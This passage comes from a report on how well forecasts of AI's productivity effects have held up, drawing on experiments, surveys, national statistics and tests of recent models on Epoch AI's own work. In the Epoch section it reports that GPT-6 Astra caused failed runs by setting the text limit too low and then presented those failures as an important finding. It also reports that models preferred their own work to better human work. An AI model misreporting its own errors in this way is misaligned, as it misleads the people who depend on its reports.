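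Later outcomes suggest that recruiters did not make more offers merely because they were lenient. Applicants interviewed by AI were also 18% more likely to start work. Among people who had accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to still be in the job after a month. In the revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the hired workers were no less productive.

In the transcripts, the AI covered more of the required topics on average, and applicants gave more of the kind of answers that lead to offers in interviews conducted by people. This may explain why the offer rate rose, even though about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI and 7% ran into technical problems.

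The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that productivity records exist for only some of the hires, and that one recruitment firm, one country and one kind of job are a narrow basis for predicting results elsewhere. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment firm after the study. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis.

### Errors of size, sign and order

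Expert forecasts of experiments unrelated to AI provide a baseline for judging whether these forecasts were unusually bad. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 economists and psychologists to forecast how hard online workers would try at a simple task under 15 conditions, including various payments and comparisons with other workers. Each condition had about 550 workers. The average forecast missed by 5% of the average score, and its correlation with the results was 0.77. Individual experts missed by 8% on average, and the average forecast was more accurate than 96% of them.

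Highly cited professors and experts who had written about the particular kind of incentive were no more accurate than the other experts. Students and online workers predicted the scores less accurately than the experts but ranked the conditions by effectiveness just as well. The online workers' average ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.83 for the experts.

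Averaging improves forecasts because people make different mistakes. In a simple model:

forecast = truth + shared error + personal error

Averaging *n* independent forecasts shrinks the errors particular to each forecaster roughly in proportion to 1 ÷ √n, but it doesn't shrink the error they share. Half of the economists METR surveyed forecast a time cut between 26% and 56%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 22 points. Without a shared error, the average of 34 such forecasts should be off by only about 4 points, but it was off by 58. Nearly all of the error in the average forecast was therefore shared, and surveying more economists would not have removed it.

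The error in METR's forecasts may have come from the earlier coding trials. Becker and colleagues list six previous studies of AI and programming, which all found gains, but none combined experienced developers working on their own familiar projects with a fixed measure of output. DellaVigna and Pope's experts had a better starting point than METR's forecasters, because they saw the results for three levels of pay in the same task before they forecast the rest. METR's forecasters had no earlier result from a mature open-source project.

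Forecasts are commonly too high in other research too. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied 100 projects on a website where researchers collect forecasts of their own results. For the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated the effects on average, although their average forecast predicted quite well which effects would be larger. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that behavioural scientists systematically overestimate how well interventions work and often predict worse than simple rules.

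Against that baseline, METR's forecasters made a common mistake to an extreme degree. Forecasters most reliably get the size of an effect wrong. Getting the sign wrong is more serious, because a firm then buys a harmful tool or rejects a helpful one. Forecasters made sign errors in both AI experiments, in opposite directions, but two experiments cannot show how common such errors are. Researchers are also more likely to advertise forecasts that turned out wrong, as both teams did in their abstracts. DellaVigna and Vivalt avoided this bias by including every project posted on the website over about four years.

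Which tasks AI would help most was easier to predict than how much time it would save, at least for people who knew the work. AI did not slow the Cursor programmers down on tasks where they had expected it to save a third of the time or more, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they had expected smaller savings. In TFD's reanalysis of the second trial, the tasks with the largest expected savings again gained more. Both patterns come from small groups of tasks. A programmer who had used AI only on the third of her tasks where she expected it to save the most time would probably have avoided the slowdown, even though her forecast of the gain was wrong.

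The BCG consultants who overestimated ChatGPT in Wiles and colleagues' data science trial were mostly new to coding, while the Cursor programmers had worked on their projects for years. People probably need to know a task fairly well to judge whether AI will help with it.

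## Checking whole jobs, firms and the economy

The last of the five claims concerns national productivity growth. One version is that AI will add at least one percentage point a year to that growth before 2030. The other, which follows Krugman, is that the large gains will come in the 2030s or later. No experiment can test either version, because nobody can give AI to a randomly chosen half of a country's economy, so the evidence comes from records of people's working weeks, surveys of firms and government statistics. So far the gains in these sources look much smaller than those in experiments on single tasks, partly for arithmetic reasons.

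### From a task to a working week

AI speeds up only some of the tasks in a job. The time it saves over the whole job is:

share of hours saved = Σ (share of hours × share done with AI × time cut)

The time saved on a whole job is the sum of the time saved on each task. If an office worker spends 20% of her hours on drafting, uses AI for half of that work, and finishes that half in 40% less time, she saves 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.04, or 4% of her hours. In a 40-hour week that is 96 minutes, and her output per hour rises by 4.2%. Even if AI wrote the same drafts instantly, she would save only 10% of her hours, because the rest of her work would take as long as before.

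Tasks that AI slows down count as negative savings. If she also spends 10% of her hours analysing data, uses AI for half of that work and takes 20% longer with it, she loses 1% of her hours and her total saving falls to 3%.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate how much work would have to involve AI for a forecast to come true. The table uses an assumed time saving of 40% wherever people use AI.

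| Forecast | Gain in output per hour | Hours saved | Share of working hours in which people must use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital's minimum | 10% | 9% | 23% |
| Goldman Sachs, after ten years | 16% | 14% | 34% |
| Pissarides's four-day week | 25% | 20% | 50% |

Goldman Sachs's figure is an average for all American workers, including cooks and builders, so for it to hold, office workers would have to use AI for much more than a third of their hours.

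A time saving also raises output only once. If everybody saves the same 4% of their hours this year and next, productivity rises in the first year and then stays there. To add a percentage point to growth every year, the saving has to grow by about one percentage point every year, through more users, more tasks or better tools.

As a baseline, a survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 23% of working-age Americans had used generative AI for work in the previous week. The figure is reported in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review that the economist Alex Imas updates as new studies appear. Users estimated that it saved them 5–6% of their hours, or about 1.4% across all workers. These savings are self-reported, and Bick and colleagues note that some users may have taken the saved time as leisure.

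Economists use the same kind of sum to forecast growth for a whole country, but their answers differ widely. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu weights the savings on each task by its share of the economy. According to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), he expects AI to raise American total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour, machines, buildings and all other inputs combined, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Goldman Sachs's economists forecast a gain more than twice as large in a single year, but in output per hour, which also rises when firms buy more equipment.

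### Less email, but no fewer meetings

The randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot allows the same calculation with measured hours. Before the trial, participants spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email, or 29% of a 40-hour week. A licence cut that time by 1.3 hours, about 3% of the week. Regular users saved 3.6 hours, or 9%.

Time spent on other work did not fall by a comparable amount. Workers used Copilot most often in Teams, Microsoft's program for video meetings, but they spent as long in meetings as before. They also spent as much time in Word and finished as many documents. Dillon and colleagues found that regular users completed jointly edited documents about three days sooner, out of an average of 12 days, but documents written by one person took as long as before.

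Regular users spent less time on email but replied to about as many messages as before. They also gained almost four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email. They may have used those hours productively in programs that Microsoft's logs don't cover, but the trial offers no evidence that they produced more.

Dillon and colleagues think that coordination explains much of the pattern. A worker can change how she handles her inbox on her own, but shortening a meeting requires her colleagues to agree. The median participant had only one close colleague with a licence. The half of participants with more licensed colleagues did not change their habits significantly more than the other half, but on average only 37% of their close colleagues had a licence. The trial therefore can't show what happens when a whole department gets the tool.

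Copilot use also varied greatly between employers. Workers with a licence opened it in 6% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and in 75% at the firm with the highest. The employer explained about a quarter of the variation between workers, over five times as much as the industry did. Differences in training or management could explain this, but the researchers had no data on either. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

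### Pay and hours in Denmark

Denmark has the best data on what happens to people who use these tools. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots could plausibly change early, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official monthly records of each person's pay and hours.

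About 40% of workers had already used a chatbot at work even where employers did nothing to encourage it. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own and offered training, 93% had used one, 28% used one daily, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day.

Humlum and Vestergaard compared the pay and hours of users and non-users before and after chatbots arrived. The differences were close to zero, and the confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users, for people who reported large gains and for each of the 11 occupations. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire or lay off more people than others, and their share of young workers followed the same trend.

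The Danish study is strong evidence about pay but weak evidence about productivity. Users estimated that they saved about 3% of their working hours. If employers passed on a fifth of a 3% productivity gain as higher wages, pay would rise by 0.6%, which is too small to distinguish from zero in the study's data. The researchers could not check output directly because their data on firms' revenue ended in 2022. Workers also chose whether to use a chatbot, so the comparison assumes that users' and non-users' pay would otherwise have moved in parallel.

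Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks in their job. Some of that time went to tasks that existed only because of AI, such as checking its output or writing rules for its use. About 8% of users had taken on such work where their employer gave no encouragement, and 17% where it did.

The clearest change was that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation, often IT support or office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but too few moved to raise the average. People who change jobs to earn more may also be quicker to try new tools, so the chatbots may not have caused the moves.

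### Waiting for the reviewer

A worker can save time without making the firm better off if her work then waits for someone else. Suppose a team of programmers writes 10 changes a day and their colleagues have time to review 12. If an AI tool doubles the number of changes to 20, the team finishes only 12 a day, a gain of 20%, and the review queue grows by eight changes a day.

Something like this seems to have happened at a company that set its programmers a "2x" target. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), the average programmer submitted 21 pull requests a month before the target and 43 in April 2026. Active days rose only from 14 to 15 a month, so most of the increase did not come from extra days. But programmers also did more outside their usual hours, and the time between the first and last recorded action of the day grew by about 40 minutes. (Part of that growth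 is an artefact, since every additional pull request leaves a time stamp.)

The company did not randomise anything, and staff who know that managers want twice as much output may split their work into smaller pieces. So if review was the bottleneck, as the title suggests, the doubling overstates the gain.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues for measuring a whole workflow, up to the point where somebody uses the result, because "some of what looks like saved time is moved time". A reader may have to do the thinking that the writer skipped, or a colleague may have to repair an error months later. Lijo proposes calculating how costly an undetected error would have to be to cancel out the tool's savings. For example, if AI saves an analyst one hour per report but lets through one extra error in every ten reports, the firm gains only if fixing that error takes less than ten hours.

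Scientists report a similar queue. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, or 17% of a 40-hour week. But 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. AI can suggest many hypotheses quickly, but laboratories still have the same capacity to test them.

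A growing backlog can help, since a scientist with more ideas to choose from can test better ones. But it means that saving seven hours might not produce 17% more finished research, or even any more. The researchers came from MIT, Google and Google's subsidiary Google DeepMind, and the last two sell or develop AI. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats checking AI-generated ideas as the most urgent problem for science funders.

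### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used some form of AI, and 41% used language models to write text. Yet 89% of executives said AI had had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The average effect was a rise of 0.29%.

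That average is a rough estimate. Executives chose among five answers, from a large fall to a large rise, and the researchers counted a "small" rise as 2.5% and a "large" one as 7.5%. An executive whose firm gained half a per cent would probably have answered "no impact". The sample is a strength, because central banks or universities recruited the executives, and the same surveys have tracked national output and employment well for years.

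Light use may explain much of the result. American employees in a companion survey said they used AI for about 1.8 hours a week. If AI cut the time for that work by 40%, the same work would have taken 3 hours without AI, so each employee would have saved 1.2 hours, or 3% of a 40-hour week. Only some of that saving would show up in sales.

Other surveys of firms give somewhat higher numbers. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveyed about 750 executives, and Imas reports that their 2025 revenue implied gains of about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in most other industries. The executives thought the gains were larger. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers attributed the difference to output that had yet to arrive. Overconfidence could also explain it, as it did for the programmers who used Cursor.

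Imas also cites an analysis of more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024, which estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4%. The analysis compared them with similar American firms to separate the effect of AI from the tendency of good firms to adopt it early. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the estimate also covers older kinds of AI. The 4% applies only to firms that adopted AI, while the 0.29% is an average over all firms.

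Executives expect much larger gains over the next three years, averaging 1.4% across the four countries and 2.25% in the United States. The US forecast works out to 0.75 percentage points a year, so even if these forecasts come true, the gains would fall short of the one point a year that the optimistic version of the claim requires.

### The national figures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures labour productivity as an index of output divided by an index of hours worked. On 5 November 2026 it estimated that productivity outside farming had grown at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Growth over the whole year was lower, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. On 8 December the bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the two figures to 4.9%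 and 2.4%. The quarterly rate moved by 1.3 points in about a month, more than the entire AI effect under discussion, so a single quarter can't settle whether AI has had that effect.

Averages over several years are steadier, but they depend on which years people choose. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, compared the period since mid-2022 with the 2010s in a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies used 2013 to 2019 as his baseline in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the customer support study, looked at 2025 alone. So did The Economist, in an early 2026 article that The Nightly ran in Australia as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*.

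| Source | Recent growth per year | Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson | 2.7% (2025) | 1.4% (past decade) | +1.3 |
| CSIS | 2.4% (since 2022) | 1.3% (2013–2019) | +1.1 |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2.3% (since late 2019) | 1.5% (2007–2019) | +0.8 |
| Syverson | 2.2% (since mid-2022) | 1.5% (2010s) | +0.7 |
| The Nightly | 1.9% (2025, estimate) | about 2% (long run) | −0.1 |

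Productivity has almost certainly grown faster than in the 2010s. The Economist estimated its low figure before the official data came out, and compared it with a longer period of stronger growth. But the differences in the table reflect every cause of the change in growth, so AI can account for only part of them.

Syverson doubts that AI started the acceleration in productivity, which began in mid-2022, before ChatGPT and while investment in AI was still small. Americans were also changing jobs and founding companies at unusually high rates then. He checked whether industries that use AI more had contributed more to the acceleration. They had, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be chance. Excluding retail, where productivity rose quickly despite little use of AI, makes the relationship more than twice as strong, but Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient industry is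 risky.

Luck's alternative explanation is that firms kept more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and then gradually let the number fall. Since 2022, output has grown at about its old pace while hours have grown much more slowly, whereas output sped up during the internet boom of the late 1990s. Luck tested six ratings of how exposed each industry is to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with the chatbot Claude. None predicted which industries had the largest changes in hours or productivity, but the number of surplus workers did.

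His industry data end in 2024, so they can't rule out an effect from the more capable tools of 2025 and 2026. The latest quarter also seems to fit his account less well, because output rose at an annual rate of 4.9% while hours did not change, though a single quarter is weak evidence.

Luck also points to total factor productivity, which grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, after adjustment for how hard firms were working their staff and machines. Output per hour grew by about 2.5% over the same period. Researchers at the Federal Reserve noticed a similar gap but were more hopeful, according to Fortune (2026), because output per hour also began to accelerate before total factor productivity in the mid-1990s, and a boom followed. Luck replies that hours were rising then, whereas recently they have hardly grown.

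### Why the gains could be there but invisible

Official statistics may miss the early gains from a technology that forces firms to reorganise. Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock call the resulting pattern the *productivity J-curve*, because measured productivity first dips and then climbs.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a year. Five of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI, so output falls to 95 and measured productivity falls by 5%. The firm has built something valuable, but statisticians count the five salaries as a cost and don't count the new organisation as output. A year later the five return to their jobs, the new organisation works, and output reaches 110. Measured productivity rises by 16%, which overstates the improvement because part of the gain comes from the earlier investment, which never appeared in the accounts.

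For earlier technologies, the three economists found that the phase in which productivity is understated could last well over a decade. Humlum and Vestergaard think Denmark may be in this phase now, because employers there have invested in training and new tasks without a visible change in pay.

The J-curve is a good reason not to treat slow growth as proof that AI has failed. But a technology with small gains would look the same for years, so a forecaster who relies on the J-curve should say when growth will pick up.

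### From February to November 2026

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the productivity take-off was already visible, and Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported his view that the economy was moving into a "harvest phase". His main evidence was that the government had revised its count of jobs down by about 403,000 while output growth stayed strong. Producing the same output with fewer workers means higher productivity, but these figures don't show what caused it.

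The same month, the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for the US Congress, included gains from AI in its projections for the first time. Luck estimates that if the recent pickup proves temporary, the government will have to borrow up to $2.2 trillion more over ten years than it expects.

Imas had written that gains from individual studies were not yet appearing in national data, but in March he saw signs of them in the revised figures. At the top of the review, Imas reported that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had been sceptical, agreed with Brynjolfsson that the numbers reflect a boost from AI. But further down, Imas wrote that Furman thinks only that AI "may be contributing". By Furman's calculation, growth since 2019 was the second-fastest of any business cycle since 1973, but only average for the period since the Second World War.

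In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published on 9 November 2026, Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. Those gains come from spending on AI, not from using it as the claim requires. His November verdict need not contradict his March one, because a small but real contribution can be hard to demonstrate.

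### What can be judged before 2030

Krugman's short-term forecast has held up. He wrote in March 2023 that language models should not change growth projections for the following year, and nobody has found a clear effect on national productivity in that period. Expectations of large economy-wide gains within two or three years of ChatGPT's release were wrong.

It is harder to say whether Goldman Sachs's forecast is behind schedule, because its ten years begin only when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. In December 2025, 17% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026). In the Atlanta Fed's panel of executives, the share was 78%. The two surveys ask different questions of different firms. By the Census Bureau's figure, the ten years have not yet started.

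Brynjolfsson has bet Robert Gordon, a well-known sceptic about new technology, that American productivity will grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from 2020 to the end of 2029, as *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* recounts. Growth has averaged about 2.3% since late 2019, so Brynjolfsson would win even if it slowed to roughly 0.8% a year from now on. But much of his lead dates from before ChatGPT was released, and winning would not show that AI was responsible.

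The main claim therefore remains undecided. For the optimists to be right, AI would have to add one percentage point to yearly growth by the end of 2029, and economists would have to be able to trace the increase to AI. The most useful evidence would be industry figures for 2025 and 2026 showing faster growth in the firms and industries that use AI most. If growth stays high but heavy users do no better than others, AI is probably not the cause.

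## Forecasting the next uneven set of abilities

A manager deciding this winter whether to buy an AI tool needs a forecast for her own team before national productivity figures settle. In the experiments, the effect of AI differed between memos and spreadsheets, between new and experienced support agents, and between one year's tools and the next. A single percentage for "knowledge work" would therefore be wrong for some of her team's work.

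### What the forecast should state

A forecast for a tool with uneven abilities takes six steps:

1. List the team's tasks and the share of working hours that each one takes.
2. For each task, estimate how much AI will change the time needed to reach the usual quality, and put a range around the estimate.
3. Give a probability that AI will make the task slower or the result worse.
4. Name the workers, and separate new from experienced staff if the effect should differ.
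5. Name the model, the way people will use it (a chat window, say, or an agent that can open files) and the dates.
6. Say what somebody will measure, and which result would count against the forecast.

Nobody who put a figure on the gains in 2022 and early 2023 took the third step.

Anson Ho, a researcher at the AI research group Epoch AI, came close to this procedure in February 2026, when he tested AI on parts of his own job. One task in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* was moving an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter. ChatGPT Atlas moved some of the text to the newsletter but handled the footnotes badly. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of doing the whole task, very slowly, by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028. He counted a task as complete only if the result was good enough that he would want to use it. His forecast is easy to check because it includes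 dates, probabilities and a standard for success. But it covers what AI can do nearly alone, and doesn't estimate how much time a person would save by working with it.

### Exposure scores and actual use

*Exposure scores*, which rate what share of a job's tasks AI could in principle speed up, are a natural starting point for the first step. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published the best-known set for language models in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), using task descriptions from a US government database of occupations. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could cut the time for each task by at least half without lowering quality. The possible answers were yes with the model alone, yes with extra software built around it, and no.

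The main version of the score counts the second group of tasks at half weight:

exposure = share of tasks (model alone) + ½ × share of tasks (model and extra software)

If a job has ten equally important tasks, of which three need only the model and four need extra software, its score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Leaving out the four tasks that need extra software gives 0.3, and counting them fully gives 0.7.

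The score doesn't measure the size of the gain beyond that threshold. A task that AI would shorten by 30% counts as unexposed, and so does one whose results AI would make worse. Wrong but convincing AI output could even raise the score. BCG's brand case, for example, sounds like suitable work for a language model.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared Eloundou's scores and three other sets of scores with what workers do. They ran four waves of a national US survey between August 2025 and May 2026. They asked each worker's occupation, showed the ten most important tasks for it, and asked which of these the worker regularly did and which they used AI for.

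Exposure scores explained 5% to 53% of the variation in AI use between occupations and 7% to 44% of the variation between tasks, depending on the set of scores. Clerical and administrative staff used AI less than their scores implied, perhaps because of modest technical skills or rules on private data. People in some low-scoring jobs used AI a lot, and these jobs tended to have a lot of autonomy. A forecaster should therefore check an exposed task against the rules and habits of the office before assuming people will use AI for it.

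Bick and colleagues also describe use as "widespread but shallow". Workers use AI in many occupations and tasks, but within most of them fewer than half do. Two accountants with the same duties may differ more in their use of AI than an average accountant and an average lawyer. (Use is not the same as benefit, of course. The programmers who lost time with Cursor were using it too.)

Chatbot conversation records are a weaker guide to the task list. In one dataset, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of American workers have a job whose official task list includes it. Most people edit as part of another task, such as preparing a legal document, and software usually can't determine the document's purpose from the chat alone. Measures from Claude, ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the survey were poorly correlated, with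 no pair above 0.4. This may be one reason the rating from Claude conversations in Luck's study failed to predict which industries became more productive.

A forecaster could sort the remaining tasks using the four questions that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues apply to experiments: how much knowledge a task needs, how clear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks or people, and how much context it requires. They call a task complex if it is demanding on at least three of these. By this test, writing a press release from a full brief is simple, but setting a price for a long-standing customer probably isn't.

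### How much a newer model adds

Most experiments tested a model that firms have since replaced, so a forecaster has to guess how much the newer one changes the result. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, measured this directly in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, the 2025 experiment that gave professionals one of 13 models or none. The tasks averaged about 26 minutes. Participants earned $15 for each adequate piece of work and another $15 if an experienced professional graded it at least 5 out of 7.

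People with any of the models earned 81% more basic pay per minute, and their average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9. Each additional year of model releases cut the time by roughly a further 8%. If a proposal takes 45 minutes with this year's model, it should take about 41 with next year's and 38 with the one after that. Merali attributes 56% of the improvement to greater computing power in training and 44% to better methods.

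That 8% is only just statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.04). Merali also dated the group without AI to November 2022, as if it had used a model from that month. Unless the calculation accounts separately for having any AI at all, part of the 8% will come from the gap between AI and no AI, and the yearly gain from better models will be less than 8%.

The effect was also uneven between tasks. AI raised earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing. On tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a Gantt chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the increase was $0.34 a minute and could have been due to chance. Participants could use AI only through a text chat window, so agents that can operate a spreadsheet may do much better on such tasks.

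Newer models did better work on their own, but people who used them did not hand in better work than people who used older ones. Merali thinks users stop when the result seems good enough. The bonus gave them no reason to aim for a grade above 5, but the average grade was well below that, so pay can explain only part of the lack of improvement.

An earlier experiment under the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), covered 300 professional translators. A model trained with ten times the computing power made them 12.3% faster and improved their grades, with gains four times larger for less skilled translators. The later experiment found a time cut of 6.3%, about half as much, so a trend from translation would be a poor guide to an accounts department. Merali's national projections also differ, from at least 6.9% extra American productivity over ten years in the first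 paper to about 20% in the second.

### What expert panels can and cannot supply

A forecaster can also ask experts. The largest recent panel is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, it collected predictions from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in companies or think tanks, 38 forecasters with excellent track records, and 401 members of the public.

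Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated two questions that most forecasts of AI combine. They asked how likely AI was to reach each of three levels of ability by 2030, and then what would happen to the American economy at each level. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical work.

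On average, the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%. Yet their median forecast for economic growth in 2030 was 2.5% a year, only slightly above the usual official projections of about 2%. Many expected firms to adapt slowly or other bottlenecks to hold growth back. For the rapid scenario, their median was 3.5%, but they were very uncertain about growth in 2050, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. Experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

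A panel on national growth can't say how long a proposal will take in one office, but a manager can borrow its method. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that next year's tool will be able to search the firm's old emails, and that it would then cut the time for proposals by 50% and otherwise by 15%, her average forecast is:

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 15% = 29%

She should keep her forecast for each case as well as the combined 29%, because she doesn't expect a 29% cut in either case. If the tool turns out to have no access to the emails, she can lower her forecast to 15% at once.

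### Too low about ability, too high about gains

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored about 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In the second half of 2025, he expected AI to solve 32% of the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most, but models reached 94% by September. He forecast 23% on a programming test for the same date, and models passed 50% a year before then. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

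Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median answer in another survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath for 2025 and about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use. The one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Todd chose which forecasts to score and graded his own, but his misses are too big for that to matter much. Most of the errors were also in the same direction.

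Forecasts for particular workplaces often erred in the other direction by being too optimistic, as with the programmers who used Cursor. The Philippine recruiters were an exception, since they expected too little from the AI interviewer. Todd did not find this excess optimism in forecasts for the whole economy. Most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

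People can underestimate AI's ability and still overestimate its benefit, because the benefit also depends on how people use it. The earlier formula for the time a task takes with AI, t = p + c + f × h, shows how this can happen. Suppose a report takes 60 minutes by hand and 5 minutes to request from AI. A forecaster expects 60% of the AI's drafts to be usable and forgets that someone must check them, so the forecast is 5 + 0 + 0.4 × 60 = 29 minutes. In fact 94% are usable, but every draft takes 35 minutes to check, so the average time is 5 + 35 + 0.06 × 60 = 43.6 minutes.

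| | Usable drafts | Time per report | Time cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 60% | 5 + 0 + 0.40 × 60 = 29 minutes | 52% |
| Result | 94% | 5 + 35 + 0.06 × 60 = 43.6 minutes | 27% |

The forecaster greatly underestimated the model and still predicted nearly twice the actual saving. Merali's experiment includes a real case like this, in which the models' own work improved but the quality of the work people did with them did not.

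The same arithmetic can produce a sudden jump in productivity. Once drafts are reliable enough that people can safely stop checking them, the 35 minutes of checking disappear, and a report takes less than 9 minutes. A manager who assumed that next year's gain would resemble this year's would then have forecast much too small a gain.

Tests on paid work show fast progress and a large remaining gap. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges compare the results with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index was first published. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%, but its work was still worse on more than four in five projects.

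### Current models on Epoch AI's own work

BCG's consultants encountered the jagged frontier with GPT-4, a 2023 model. Epoch AI has tested whether the unevenness persists in far stronger models. Its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own work in October, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues warn that this is still a failure, since a person would have to find and fix the remaining faults. The models may also have met the easier criteria, so they may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job.

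The models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. GPT-6 Astra, running a small experiment on other models, set their limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style.

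*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round of tests, published on 17 November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general ability. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

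That preference matters to anyone who plans to have an AI check its own drafts or another AI's. A general ranking would have hidden the 17-point gap, which is a good reason to name the model in a forecast. Epoch's index had already shown smaller differences between kinds of work. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in programming.

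Epoch's tests are a limited guide to other offices because the tasks come from one small research organisation, whose own staff set the standard. Hong and colleagues also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops each task that AI masters, the average score will understate what AI can do for the whole organisation. The models also worked without a colleague to correct them, so the scores don't measure how much time a researcher would save by working with them.

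Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reached a similar view after using Fable 5.2 before its release. He considers it almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people on important parts of many tasks. He writes that the unevenness is harder to describe now that it is no longer a matter of simple errors or invented facts. It is probably harder for users to notice too. A reader can look up an invented citation in a minute, but would need to know the data to see what is missing from a report with a dull main finding.

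### A forecast for one office team

The following team and all its numbers are invented. Ten people in the sales office of a furniture wholesaler will have Claude Fable 5.2 in a chat window, without access to the firm's files, from January to March 2027. Four of them joined within the past year. Their manager writes down five groups of tasks, and her estimates for the first four start from the experiments:

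- **Emails and proposals.** Field experiments found productivity gains of 15–30%, or time cuts of 13–23%. She puts emails inside that range, and proposals slightly above it because they contain more writing.
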